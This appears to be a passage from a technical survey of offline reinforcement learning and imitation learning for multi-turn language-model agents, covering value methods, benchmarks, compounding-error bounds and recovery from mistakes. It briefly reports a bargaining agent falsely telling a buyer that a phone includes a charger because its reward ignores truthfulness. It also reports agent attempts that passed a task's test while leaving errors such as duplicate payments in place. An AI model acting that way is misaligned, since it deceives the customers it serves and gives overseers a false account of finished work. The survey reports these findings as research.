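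The agent can still choose a reply too often if its imitation probability is small but non-zero and its value is inflated. If the free kettle has a probability of 0.0001 and an inflated value of 2.0, the agent would promise it about 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 4$, but almost always with $\beta = 16$. For this reason, ILQL includes a small amount of the conservative penalty. It also uses the lower of two $Q$ estimates in its targets.

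### Predicting observed returns

The simplest method, Monte Carlo, trains the network to predict the return that followed each logged reply, minimising $(G_t - Q_\theta(h_t,a_t))^2$. The target contains no value estimates, so taking a maximum cannot inflate it, and errors in later estimates cannot spread to earlier turns. The developer then uses the learned values to reweight the imitation model, much as in ILQL.

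Each target is the outcome of a single conversation and can be noisy. A more basic limit is that $Q$ estimates the outcome when staff make all the later choices. Suppose staff sometimes asked for a photograph of the damage. After asking, they sent a replacement at once in 20% of cases, which succeeded 90% of the time, and sent the customer a long form in the other 80%, which succeeded 10% of the time. Asking for the photograph therefore led to success in 26% of cases. If conversations without a photograph succeeded half the time, a Monte Carlo agent learns not to ask, although asking and then sending a replacement is the best plan in the log.

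ILQL can find this plan only with a high enough expectile. With $\tau = 0.7$, the history after the photograph has a value of 0.39, still below 0.5. With $\tau = 0.99$, the value is 0.87, so the agent asks.

### Learning values through a supervised loss

Q-learning usually replaces or supplements a language model's output layer, which produces probabilities, with a new layer that has to learn values from scratch and fit targets that keep changing during training. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) keeps the original output layer and trains its probabilities to represent the values.

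The method uses the standard imitation loss with weights. A logged token $a$ has weight $w$ and the remaining $1-w$ goes in equal parts to all other tokens in the vocabulary $\mathcal{A}$:

$$-\left[w \log p_\theta(a \mid h) + \sum_{a' \ne a} \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} \log p_\theta(a' \mid h)\right], \qquad w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a' \mid h')}{\hat\pi_\beta(a' \mid h')}$$

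The weight is an estimate of the token's value, on a scale where total returns lie between 0 and 1. If the refund and store credit are single tokens with values of 0.8 and 0.4, the network learns a probability of about $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ for the refund and $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$ for store credit, and spreads the other 0.3 thinly over the vocabulary. The target contains a ratio because dividing by the imitation probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, recovers the values.

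Hong and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the learned probability of every token whose value is not negligible lies between $\hat\pi_\beta Q^*$ and $Q^*$. The probability is therefore never too high for these tokens, but it can be far too low for a rare one. For example, a token worth 0.9 that staff chose 1% of the time may get a learned probability of only 0.009.

The agent's final policy is proportional to $\hat\pi_\beta \exp(\beta p_\theta)$. Since $p_\theta$ cannot exceed 1, an error in it can multiply a token's weight by at most $e^\beta$, whereas an ordinary value estimate has no upper bound. The ratio in the training target is also unbounded and could be large for a token with a tiny imitation probability, so the method depends on a good imitation model.

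### Bargaining on Craigslist

Verma, Fu and colleagues tested their method on bargaining over second-hand goods and flats. Their log contains 6,682 advertisements from the classified-ads site Craigslist, with conversations in which pairs of online workers played buyer and seller. The agent plays the seller and receives a reward of ten times the sale price divided by the list price, or −20 if the talks end in a rejection.

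The first of the three versions only restricts the candidates, the second adds conservative Q-learning, and the third trains a small network to propose prices, penalizing it for moving away from the prices in the log. Each version negotiated 200 times with each of five simulated buyers. Revenue is the sale price as a share of the list price, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Seller | Deals closed | Mean revenue |
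|---|---|---|
| CHAI, restricted candidates only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI with conservative Q-learning | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI with a penalty on unusual prices | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 without values | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Retrieval agent, rewarded for conversation length | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| Retrieval agent, rewarded for fairness | 72.8% | 0.54 |
| Retrieval agent, rewarded for its own gain | 42.4% | 0.42 |

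The clearest result is the gap between GPT-2 alone and GPT-2 with a value network, since both generate text with the same language model. The choice of remedy mattered much less. No version in the table takes a maximum over unrestricted text, so we can't tell from it how badly plain Q-learning would have done.

The retrieval agents came from earlier work by He and colleagues, who designed their dialogue moves by hand and trained them online against a simulated partner. The best of them earned as much as CHAI but closed fewer deals than CHAI's conservative version. The simulated buyers came from the same work, and some retrieval agents did badly with particular buyers. For instance, the fairness agent never closed a deal with the fairness buyer. CHAI's results varied less from buyer to buyer.

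In a study with 16 people, each person negotiated twice with three sellers and rated them on fluency, coherence, staying on topic and seeming human. The simplest version of CHAI scored 15.84 out of 20, GPT-2 alone 12.84 and a retrieval agent 11.25. These ratings don't show whether CHAI also gets better prices from people.

In one example, a human buyer asks whether a phone comes with a charger, and CHAI says it does, although the advertisement never mentions one. The reward depends on the sale, not on whether CHAI's claims are true, and Verma, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the agent no incentive to be truthful.

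### LMRL-Gym

Abdulhai and colleagues compared most of these approaches on common logs. Five of the eight tasks in LMRL-Gym are text versions of games:

- Maze, which has 1,240 logged attempts
- Text-Nav, where the agent has to carry stale food from the living room to the kitchen fridge
- Wordle, where it has six guesses at a five-letter word
- Chess, against a version of the Stockfish engine of modest strength
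- Endgames, which are chess positions with only a few pieces left

Maze and Text-Nav each come in two versions, only one of which tells the agent where it is. The other three tasks are conversations. In 20 Questions, the agent identifies one of 158 objects by asking yes-or-no questions. In Guess My City, it can ask open questions to work out which of 100 large cities is its partner's home. In Car Dealer, it sells a car to a buyer who loves discounts, wants many features or is impatient.

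Every trained agent is a GPT-2 model, ranging from the small version for the games to the 1.5-billion-parameter version for Car Dealer. GPT-4 was prompted with a few examples and not trained. A score of 0 is the minimum return, 50 is the log's average and 100 is the maximum for the task. PPO and online filtered imitation collect new interactions during training, so only the first four methods learn from the log alone.

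| Task | ILQL | Monte Carlo | Filtered imitation | Imitation | Online PPO | Online filtered imitation | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, location shown | 99.9 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 58.2 | 79.7 | 57.4 | 78.2 |
| Maze, location hidden | 76.3 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 53.1 | 42.4 | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| Text-Nav, location shown | 91.8 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 87.1 | 74.5 | 67.5 |
| Text-Nav, location hidden | 83.7 | 71.6 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 | 40.2 |
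| Wordle | 97.7 | 94.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 95.2 | 15.4 |
| Chess | 47.3 | 46.5 | 42.9 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 0 |
| Endgames | 45.8 | 50.2 | 17.7 | 35.1 | 77.5 | 36.2 | 0 |
| 20 Questions | 82.9 | 87.1 | 77.1 | 57.1 | 72.9 | 55.2 | 95.7 |
| Guess My City | 75.0 | 88.0 | 48.0 | 30.0 | 49.9 | 31.6 | 92.3 |
| Car Dealer | 46.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 44.5 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 53.5 |

ILQL's large gains came on tasks where no single logged attempt shows the full solution. Abdulhai and colleagues divided the maze into three parts and kept each logged attempt inside one part, with 85% of moves made at random. The only successful attempts started in the same part as the goal, so an agent has to join pieces of different attempts to cross the maze. Text-Nav has a similar split between two halves of a house. Bootstrapping passes the goal's value back across the joins, while Monte Carlo values distant starting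 points only by the attempts made from them, which all failed.

On the three conversation tasks, the order reverses. Monte Carlo beats ILQL by 13 points on Guess My City and by 11 on Car Dealer, where ILQL scores below the log's average. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping is harder to scale to complex text. That may be part of the reason, but Monte Carlo also did better on Endgames, where the text of chess moves is simple. It won 69% of games there, while ILQL won 57%.

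The settings also differed. ILQL used an expectile of 0.99 on the mazes and 0.7 everywhere else, so it only mildly favoured rare good replies in the conversations. Its $\beta$ in the conversations was 4, against 16 for Monte Carlo. Both methods included the conservative penalty.

Monte Carlo beat filtered imitation in all ten rows of the table, and ILQL beat it in nine. Several of these gaps are small and the table has no error bars, so the chess row in particular is weak evidence. A perfect copy of the log would score about 50, but imitation scores ranged from 30.0 on Guess My City to 79.9 on Wordle.

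#### The simulated partners

The three conversation tasks use no human data. For 20 Questions and Guess My City, Abdulhai and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 write both sides of 1,000 conversations. They fine-tuned one model to ask questions like GPT-3.5 and another to answer like it, then had the two models generate 100,000 conversations with each other. The paper identifies these models as GPT-2 medium in the main text but as FLAN-T5-XL in the appendix. Abdulhai and colleagues built the Car Dealer log of 19,000 conversations in a similar way.

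In LMRL-Gym, the model that gave the answers in the log also gives them during testing, so the benchmark measures what happens when the agent's replies change while the partner's way of responding stays fixed. The shop in the kettle example can't rely on this, because next year's customers may differ from last year's.

This construction may have helped GPT-4, which beat every trained agent only on 20 Questions and Guess My City. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute these wins to the simulators having been trained on GPT-3.5 conversations. The simulators learned from GPT-3.5's questions, so they may cope best with the kind of questions another OpenAI model would ask. However, GPT-4 also knew far more about cities and household objects than GPT-2 did, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Both models are now several generations old, so GPT-4's zeros at chess don't show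 what prompting can achieve today.

Sixteen people rated samples of the conversations for naturalness. They gave at least a neutral rating to 59% of those with the Monte Carlo agent and 56% of those from GPT. Abdulhai and colleagues present the simulators as a way to compare training methods, and accept that the simulators' responses may be far from what people would say. They published a later version with the same eight tasks at the ICML conference in July 2025, but the scores in the table are from the 2023 version.

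### Newer comparisons

*Q-SFT* addressed the weak results of bootstrapping on text tasks. With GPT-2 medium, it averaged −13.1 on 20 Questions, where each wrong question subtracts 1 from the score, against −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for imitation. It matched ILQL on Wordle. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that fits a description, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.55 for imitation and 0.57 for ArCHer, another value-based method. Hong and colleagues also trained models of three sizes on a tenth of the 20 Questions log. *Q-SFT*'s lead over ILQL grew with model size, which fits their argument that keeping the original output layer preserves more of a model's existing knowledge.

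*Q-SFT* does not compare its method with Monte Carlo or filtered imitation. In LMRL-Gym, Monte Carlo was the best method on 20 Questions among those that learned from the log alone, with an average of −13.9. *Q-SFT*'s average of −13.1, in the same units, is better, but the two numbers come from different experiments. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain over ILQL a developer could get just by dropping the bootstrapping.

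The more recent *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) tests whether invented conversations can fill the gaps in a log. It includes both Monte Carlo and ILQL, and uses some larger models. The researchers kept the first two steps of a logged interaction and had a language model write the rest, playing both the agent and its partner. They trained GPT-2 on 20 Questions and Car Dealer, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B on WebShop. They then tested the models on kinds of objects, car brands and products that were not in the training logs.

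Adding the invented conversations lowered ILQL's score in five of seven settings, though none of the drops was much more than two standard errors. It raised Monte Carlo's score in three settings, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The extra data contains replies that the log lacks, but the language model also invented what followed them, so a value estimate trained on those outcomes can be as wrong as one that extrapolates.

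The researchers' remedy, BOOST, learns a weight for every conversation, real or invented, and raises the weights of those that improve the agent's value estimates on a small set of real validation data. With Monte Carlo and a small log, BOOST raised Llama's WebShop score from 0.24 to 0.40. Invented conversations that resembled real ones tended to get higher weights, with correlations between weight and distance from the log ranging from −0.10 to −0.49. When the researchers used a cruder selection method, discarding invented conversations that the generating model labeled unsuccessful, the Car Dealer score with Monte Carlo fell from 31.1 to 20.1.

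Part of the benefit comes from the validation data, which was drawn from the same categories as the test and which plain training did not use. Reweighting the real log, with no invented data, already raised the WebShop score to 0.32.

These results also cast doubt on the ranking from LMRL-Gym. ILQL was ahead of Monte Carlo in five of the seven settings with the plain log, including Car Dealer with both a small and a large log, but Monte Carlo was ahead in six with BOOST's weights. The tasks have the same names as those in LMRL-Gym, but the logs are smaller, the rewards differ and the test categories are new. Neither method is consistently better in conversation, so a developer would need to try both.

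### What caution costs

Suppose customers would accept a half refund 95% of the time, but no staff member ever offered one. Conservative Q-learning lowers its estimated value. ILQL and Monte Carlo have no data on it, and *Q-SFT* gives it a small share of the leftover weight. In CHAI, GPT-2 might propose it, but the value network would have to estimate its value without data. Keeping the agent close to the log stops it from promising free kettles, but also from discovering that the half refund works.

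Suppose one reply is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the value estimates are exactly right. If staff used the good reply once in a thousand times, the reweighting formula with $\beta = 4$ makes the agent use it only 5% of the time. With $\beta = 16$ the agent would use it almost always, but at that same setting one inflated estimate made the agent constantly promise free kettles. A developer who can't tell correct estimates from inflated ones has to use a smaller $\beta$, giving up some of the gain to limit the damage.

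In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and move objects, *Q-SFT* clearly beat the other trained agents but still performed poorly. Hong and colleagues' log held 10,000 attempts by GPT-3.5, of which 34% succeeded. Averaged over the six types of task, *Q-SFT* succeeded 22% of the time, imitation 14% and ILQL about 10%. The mix of tasks may differ from the log's, but *Q-SFT* exceeded the log's overall success rate on only one type, at 39%. Snell and colleagues warn that ILQL may not work when the log is highly suboptimal.

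Online training is not limited by the log in this way. On Endgames, PPO, which learned by trying its own moves, won 88% of games, while the best agent trained only on the log won 69%. Better data explains only part of PPO's advantage, since an imitator that Abdulhai and colleagues trained on PPO's games won about 40%.

Some recent methods collect new data between rounds but still keep the agent close to the available data within each round. *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization* (2026) introduces Q-Evolve, which starts from expert demonstrations and adds the agent's own interactions. In each round, it fits values to this mixture with a weighted form of the expectile method, turns them into a score for each step, and updates the agent on the same data while keeping it near the policy that produced the data. The updated agent then collects more interactions, so the data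 changes as the agent does. The paper reports better results than strong baselines on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. This supports staying close to the data, but it isn't evidence for training on a single fixed log.

The new data doesn't have to come from the latest version of the model. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) describe a method that still works when the model producing the data is more than 400 updates behind the model in training. They report that this lag is 100 times what earlier approaches allowed. As with Cursor's coding agent, though, the data comes from an earlier version of the same model, not from other people.

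### When filtered imitation is enough

Snell and colleagues ran a test on conversations about images, in which the agent asks questions until a separate model can identify the picture. The logged conversations were already close to the best possible for this task. They then changed the reward, first by adding a penalty each time the partner answered yes or no, and then by using a stricter penalty that also covered other uninformative answers. The same log became a worse guide with each change.

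| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Monte Carlo-style values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered imitation | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

With the original reward, all four methods were within the margin of error, and ILQL took about twice as long to train as imitation. With the penalties, ILQL beat filtered imitation by a large margin and Monte Carlo-style values by a smaller one. The log was poor on average in this setting, but it still contained many questions that avoided yes-or-no answers, so there were good examples to select. ILQL also beat conservative Q-learning used alone, which scored −7.32 with the yes/no penalty and was much more sensitive to its settings. A version of the MIT group's Ψ-learning scored −10.05, barely better than imitation.

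Filtered imitation is therefore sensible when the log contains plenty of interactions that are good from start to finish and when success reflects good choices. In the maze, most successful attempts began near the goal, so copying them teaches little about the rest of the maze.

The successful examples must also cover the situations the agent will meet. In LMRL-Gym, a chess agent that imitated only won games made illegal moves 35% of the time, against 25% for one that imitated every game. Abdulhai and colleagues explain that the first agent never won and reached positions unlike those in the won games. The lost games contained the examples it needed of play from bad positions.

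## What happens when the agent's own replies change the conversation?

Like the chess agent that learned only from won games, an agent in conversation can create situations that don't appear in its log. An unusual reply makes the next one more likely to be wrong, and each bad reply takes the conversation further from the log. Researchers call this compounding error. It doesn't depend on value estimates, so it also affects agents that only imitate the logged replies.

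### A tutoring conversation

Suppose a developer trains a maths tutor on conversations with good human tutors. A student asks for which values of $x$ the function $\sqrt{\sqrt{x^2-16}-3}$ is defined. The inner root must be at least 3, so $x^2$ must be at least 25. The agent instead adds 16 and 3 and requires $x^2 - 19 \ge 0$, which wrongly allows $x = 4.5$.

The student objects that the −3 is outside the inner root. Good tutors rarely make such mistakes, so the log has few examples of a student correcting the tutor or of a tutor withdrawing an answer. It has many examples of tutors building on their own previous line, which was nearly always right. The agent likewise builds on $x^2 - 19$, and the student objects again. After three rounds, the conversation history is mostly wrong working and objections, and resembles the log even less.

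*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test conversation much like this one. Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, misread the same function and repeated the mistake for 14 turns, even though a simulated student corrected it each time. The researchers had not trained this model on a log, so the transcript shows a failure to recover but is not evidence that training on a log causes one.

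### How the loss can grow with length

Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how much an agent's return can differ from that of the behaviour policy. Number the turns from 0 to $H-1$, and let $d_t^\pi(h)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ has reached history $h$ at turn $t$. The derivation uses two gaps:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_h \left|d_t^\pi(h) - d_t^{\pi_\beta}(h)\right| \qquad \varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_t^{\pi_\beta}} \sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid h) - \pi_\beta(a \mid h)\right|$$

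The first gap, $\Delta_t$, compares the histories the two policies reach. The second, $\varepsilon_t$, compares their replies after logged histories. Both range from 0 to 2. If the human tutors always give one reply and the agent gives it 99% of the time, $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.02, because the agent's probability is 0.01 lower for that reply and 0.01 higher in total for the others.

Both policies face the same opening requests, so $\Delta_0 = 0$. At turn $t$, the probabilities of each history and reply together differ by at most $\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$ in total. The student's response cannot widen this gap, because students respond in the same way to the same history and reply whoever wrote it. Therefore

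$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \Delta_t \le \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \varepsilon_i$$

If every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the expected rewards at turn $t$ differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t)$. Write $J$ for the expected return of a whole conversation, without discounting. Adding up the turns gives

$$\left|J(\pi) - J(\pi_\beta)\right| \le R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{i=0}^{t} \varepsilon_i = R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

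An error at turn $i$ counts $H-i$ times, once for that turn and once for each later turn. With $\varepsilon_i = 0.02$ throughout and $R_{\max} = 1$, the loss over 10 turns is at most $0.02 \times (10 + 9 + \dots + 1) = 0.02 \times 55 = 1.1$. Over 20 turns the limit is $0.02 \times 210 = 4.2$, so doubling the length almost quadruples the possible loss.

The limit grows more slowly if the only reward comes at the end, as in the kettle conversation. Only the last turn's term then remains, so the limit is $R_{\max}\sum_i \varepsilon_i$, or 0.2 for 10 turns and 0.4 for 20.

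The formula also counts harmless differences. If a tutor writes "well done" and the agent writes "good work", the formula treats the replies as different actions. When each whole reply is an action, $\varepsilon$ for a real agent could be close to 2, which would make the bound larger than any possible loss. The bound is more useful for explaining why length matters than for predicting how much a particular agent will lose.

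### The worst case and recovery

This result has an older counterpart in imitation learning. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved that if an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert meets, its total loss over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$, when the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem and points out that on some tasks the extra loss does grow quadratically with $T$.

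To illustrate such a task, suppose a good turn earns 1, a bad turn earns −1, and the agent has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each turn, which matches $\varepsilon = 0.02$. In one version, every turn after the first mistake is bad, while in the other, only the turn with the mistake is bad.

| Turns | Limit from the bound | Expected loss if the agent never recovers | Expected loss if it recovers at the next turn |
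|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.07 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 3.95 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 1.0 |

The bound is close to the truth for an agent that never recovers and far too pessimistic for one that recovers at once. So critics are right to call it a worst case, but whether that case is realistic depends on the agent and the task.

Ross and colleagues also proved a limit that accounts for recovery. If any single mistake adds at most $u$ to the loss of an expert who then takes over, the agent's total extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the conversation's length when $u$ is constant. A human tutor could fix the square-root mistake in one message, so $u$ is small there. However, $\epsilon$ now measures mistakes in the situations the agent itself reaches, and a low error rate on the log doesn't guarantee a low one in those situations.

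Their remedy, DAgger, collects the missing examples. The developer runs the current agent, asks an expert what they would have done at each point it reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that language model agents drift further from the expert's situations over the course of a task. It proposes letting the student model begin and having an expert model take over partway through. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns from a student and a teacher, and reports consistent gains on held-out software tasks with 4- and 8-billion-parameter students. Both methods need new interactions and an available expert, so neither works from a log alone. Ni (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, argues that developers should accept this and treat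 a policy learned from a log as a starting point for later learning, not as a finished agent.

### When imitation error need not grow

The quadratic bounds keep the error per turn fixed as conversations get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how much an imitator loses when it learns from $n$ logged interactions with the usual loss, $-\sum \log \pi(a \mid h)$. For an expert who always does the same thing after the same history, they proved that, with at least 95% probability,

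$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R \ln(40\,|\Pi|)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward that one interaction can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The number of turns does not appear in the bound. With $R = 1$, 1,000 possible policies and 1,000 logged conversations, the loss is at most 0.085, whether the conversations last 10 turns or 200.

The usual loss is a sum over the whole conversation, so a low value means the agent rarely departs from the expert anywhere in it. If the agent matches the expert throughout 98% of conversations, the other 2% can lower the average return by at most $0.02R$, however badly they go. An agent with a fixed 1% error rate per turn would depart from the expert in 18% of 20-turn conversations. Longer conversations also give the same network more examples to learn from, which can lower its error rate per turn.

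The result requires a policy that shares its parameters across turns, as a language model does. If every turn can earn a reward of 1, then $R = H$, and the limit grows in proportion to the conversation's length. If the expert's choices are partly random, the loss shrinks more slowly as the log grows. In that case, with a reward at every turn, the number of conversations needed can still grow with the square of their length. Foster and colleagues show that this extra difficulty depends on how much the random choices affect the return. Random variation in wording would do little harm if students respond equally well to each version.

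The most doubtful condition for a service agent is that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly. Shop staff may have looked at an account page or remembered a phone call that the log does not include, and a small model may be unable to copy a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when no available policy matches. They constructed cases where the best available policy is within a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert over whole sequences, but the usual loss selects a policy whose squared distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 H$ until it reaches a constant. They also proved that every loss that adds up errors token by token has a problem of this kind. Another estimator avoids it but is impractical to compute.

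Experiments by Foster and colleagues support both the theorem and its conditions. The researchers gave each imitator the same network design as its expert, so that it could match the expert. Longer episodes did not significantly increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or in the Atari game Beamrider. But the loss rose with length in a text task where a transformer had to close brackets in the right order. The researchers explain that longer sequences need a more complex expert, which is harder to learn.

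Foster and colleagues also show that, when their conditions hold, asking an expert for corrections cannot improve the guarantee in general. Corrections can still help if the expert's ordinary behaviour is complicated but the way it corrects mistakes is simple. Their theorem covers imitation, so the guarantee does not extend to an agent that departs from the logged behaviour because its value estimates favour other actions.

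### Training with a simulated user

Instead of asking an expert for corrections, a developer can train the agent in conversation with a user simulator. The agent then meets the histories that its own replies create, but a simulated student may respond differently from a real one. Wang and colleagues prove a matching limit for this error. Let $\delta_i$ be the average gap between the response probabilities of real users and the simulator at turn $i$, measured on real conversations with the agent. For any fixed policy,

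$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

With a gap of 0.02 at every turn, the limit on how misleading the agent's simulated return can be is again 1.1 for 10 turns and 4.2 for 20. The simulated return can mislead if, for example, the simulator praises a bad edit that a real user would reject. Every later turn would then build on a conversation that would not have happened with that user.

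The researchers tested both kinds of error with Gemma-3-4B as the agent. In the maths task, the agent helped a simulated student solve hard competition problems. In the editing task, it revised a document for a user whose instructions were often vague. Conversations lasted up to seven rounds, and the only reward came at the end. The reward was 1 or 0 for the maths answer. For the document, it was a BLEU score, which measures how much of the wording matches a target text.

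One agent learned to reply to fixed histories. Two others held whole conversations with Qwen2.5-7B playing the user. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B had only a written instruction to act as a user, and for the other, the researchers first fine-tuned it on 1,860 maths conversations or 16,028 editing conversations. The table also includes an agent that learned from logged conversations through direct preference optimisation. Each test used 200 problems and three runs, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

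| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Preference tuning on logged conversations | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Unadjusted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fitted simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

Training on whole conversations helped in maths, even with the unadjusted simulator. Fitting the simulator added another 2.2 points, but that is only about four problems out of 200 and less than the variation between runs. In editing, the unadjusted simulator clearly harmed the agent, which scored 6.1 points below the untrained model. That agent also wrote about 4,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,470 for the untrained model. The fitted simulator removed the harm but beat fixed histories by less than one point.

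Wang and colleagues blame the harm on simulators that accept wrong work or give away the answer. Giving away the answer is the more likely cause. The simulator had access to the target text, so the agent may have learned to rely on hints that the test user did not give. Accepting wrong work cannot explain the harm alone, since the reward depended on the final document and not on the user's opinion.

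#### What the experiment leaves open

No people took part in this experiment. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in every test and judged the maths answers. It also supplied the fixed histories and played the user in the conversations used to fit the smaller simulator. The fitted simulator therefore learned to imitate the test user, which may explain some of its advantage. The result supports training with a simulator that resembles the user the agent will meet. The experiment did not test whether fitting a simulator to human logs helps with human users, or how closely simulated users resemble real people.

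The experiment also provides little evidence about quadratic growth. It did not vary conversation length, and the same proof gives only linear growth when there is a single final reward.

It is also unclear whether the agent learned to recover from its mistakes, because the improvements identified in one run are mainly ways of avoiding them. The researchers examined 29 maths problems from that run that the untrained model failed and the agent trained with the fitted simulator solved. They attribute 62% of these successes to solving the problem directly, 24% to reading the expression correctly at the first attempt and 14% to better use of algebra.

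### Do current models recover from their own mistakes?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the drop below half would have taken 69 turns.

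The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but they did not handle errors better. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a correct history, got worse as the share of errors rose.

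Qwen3 models that reason in text before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the test counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The reasoning models therefore avoided new mistakes, but the test did not measure whether they could repair old ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found no such benefit when tools failed. Across 1,920 trials with deliberately introduced faults, reasoning versions of models noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions, took more actions and recovered no more often overall.

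The evidence is more encouraging for agents that operate computers and websites. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded tasks and found that agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They count an error as recovered once its effect on the task is gone, even if the task later fails. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site. The recovery rate was 54.8% on computer tasks, ranging from 46% to 66% across three models, and 32.8% on web tasks.

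Recovery is much rarer when nothing on the screen reveals the error and the standard for recovery is stricter. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 points at which an agent had just made a mistake, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line and receiving a success message, and had 12 models continue from there. A full recovery required the model to correct the error, do no other damage and complete the task. In tasks with a simulated customer, it also had to follow the company's rules and tell the customer about the error. The best model fully recovered in 16% of attempts without help, and in 27% when given an explanation of the error and guidance on repairing it.

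Those figures partly reflect the difficulty of the test. Dokme and colleagues confirmed that a fix existed for only 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 were impossible to fix. Most models also continued from another model's mistake, which may be harder than continuing from their own. Still, there were 12 errors with a known fix that no model ever corrected, whatever help it received. In one set of tasks, the models had trouble repairing errors as well as noticing them. Telling them that they had made an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference, but repair guidance raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 out of 228 attempts.

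In the same study, 84 attempts at a set of everyday app tasks passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. If a log recorded only whether each attempt passed, those 40 would earn full reward, and filtered imitation would copy them.

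## Do agents tuned on logs cope with new tasks, apps and users?

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can meet situations its training log doesn't cover. A customer may ask for something no earlier customer wanted, or a shop may switch to new software. Researchers test how well an agent copes with such changes by keeping part of the data out of training and testing the agent on it, and the result depends heavily on which part they keep out.

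### Holding out tasks, apps and domains

If the kettle shop sets aside a random tenth of its conversations for testing, most of them will closely resemble conversations in the training data. For example, both sets will include complaints about cracked kettles, handled by the same staff with the same database and the same 30-day rule. An agent could do well by memorising which database field holds the delivery date. Its score would predict only how well it would handle future conversations just like those in the log.

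Stricter tests leave whole groups of interactions out of training: first every conversation about one task, such as warranty claims, then everything that involved one app or website, and then a whole domain, such as travel booking for an agent trained on shopping. In the earlier formula for an interaction's probability, a new task changes the distribution of opening requests, $p(h_1)$, and a new app also changes $P$, the way the software responds to each action. The drop in score at each step shows how much the agent depends on having seen that task, app or domain in training, provided that the held-out group isn't harder than the rest.

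### What 15,283 phone demonstrations could teach

In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) measured this for agents trained only on a log. Over a year, 20 crowdworkers recorded 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 different tasks in 833 Android apps. The researchers trained a Google language model, PaLM 2S, to imitate up to 13,604 of these demonstrations. They measured step accuracy, the percentage of steps at which the model chose the recorded action or an equivalent one. The table gives the results when the model received only the overall goal, such as setting an alarm for Saturday.

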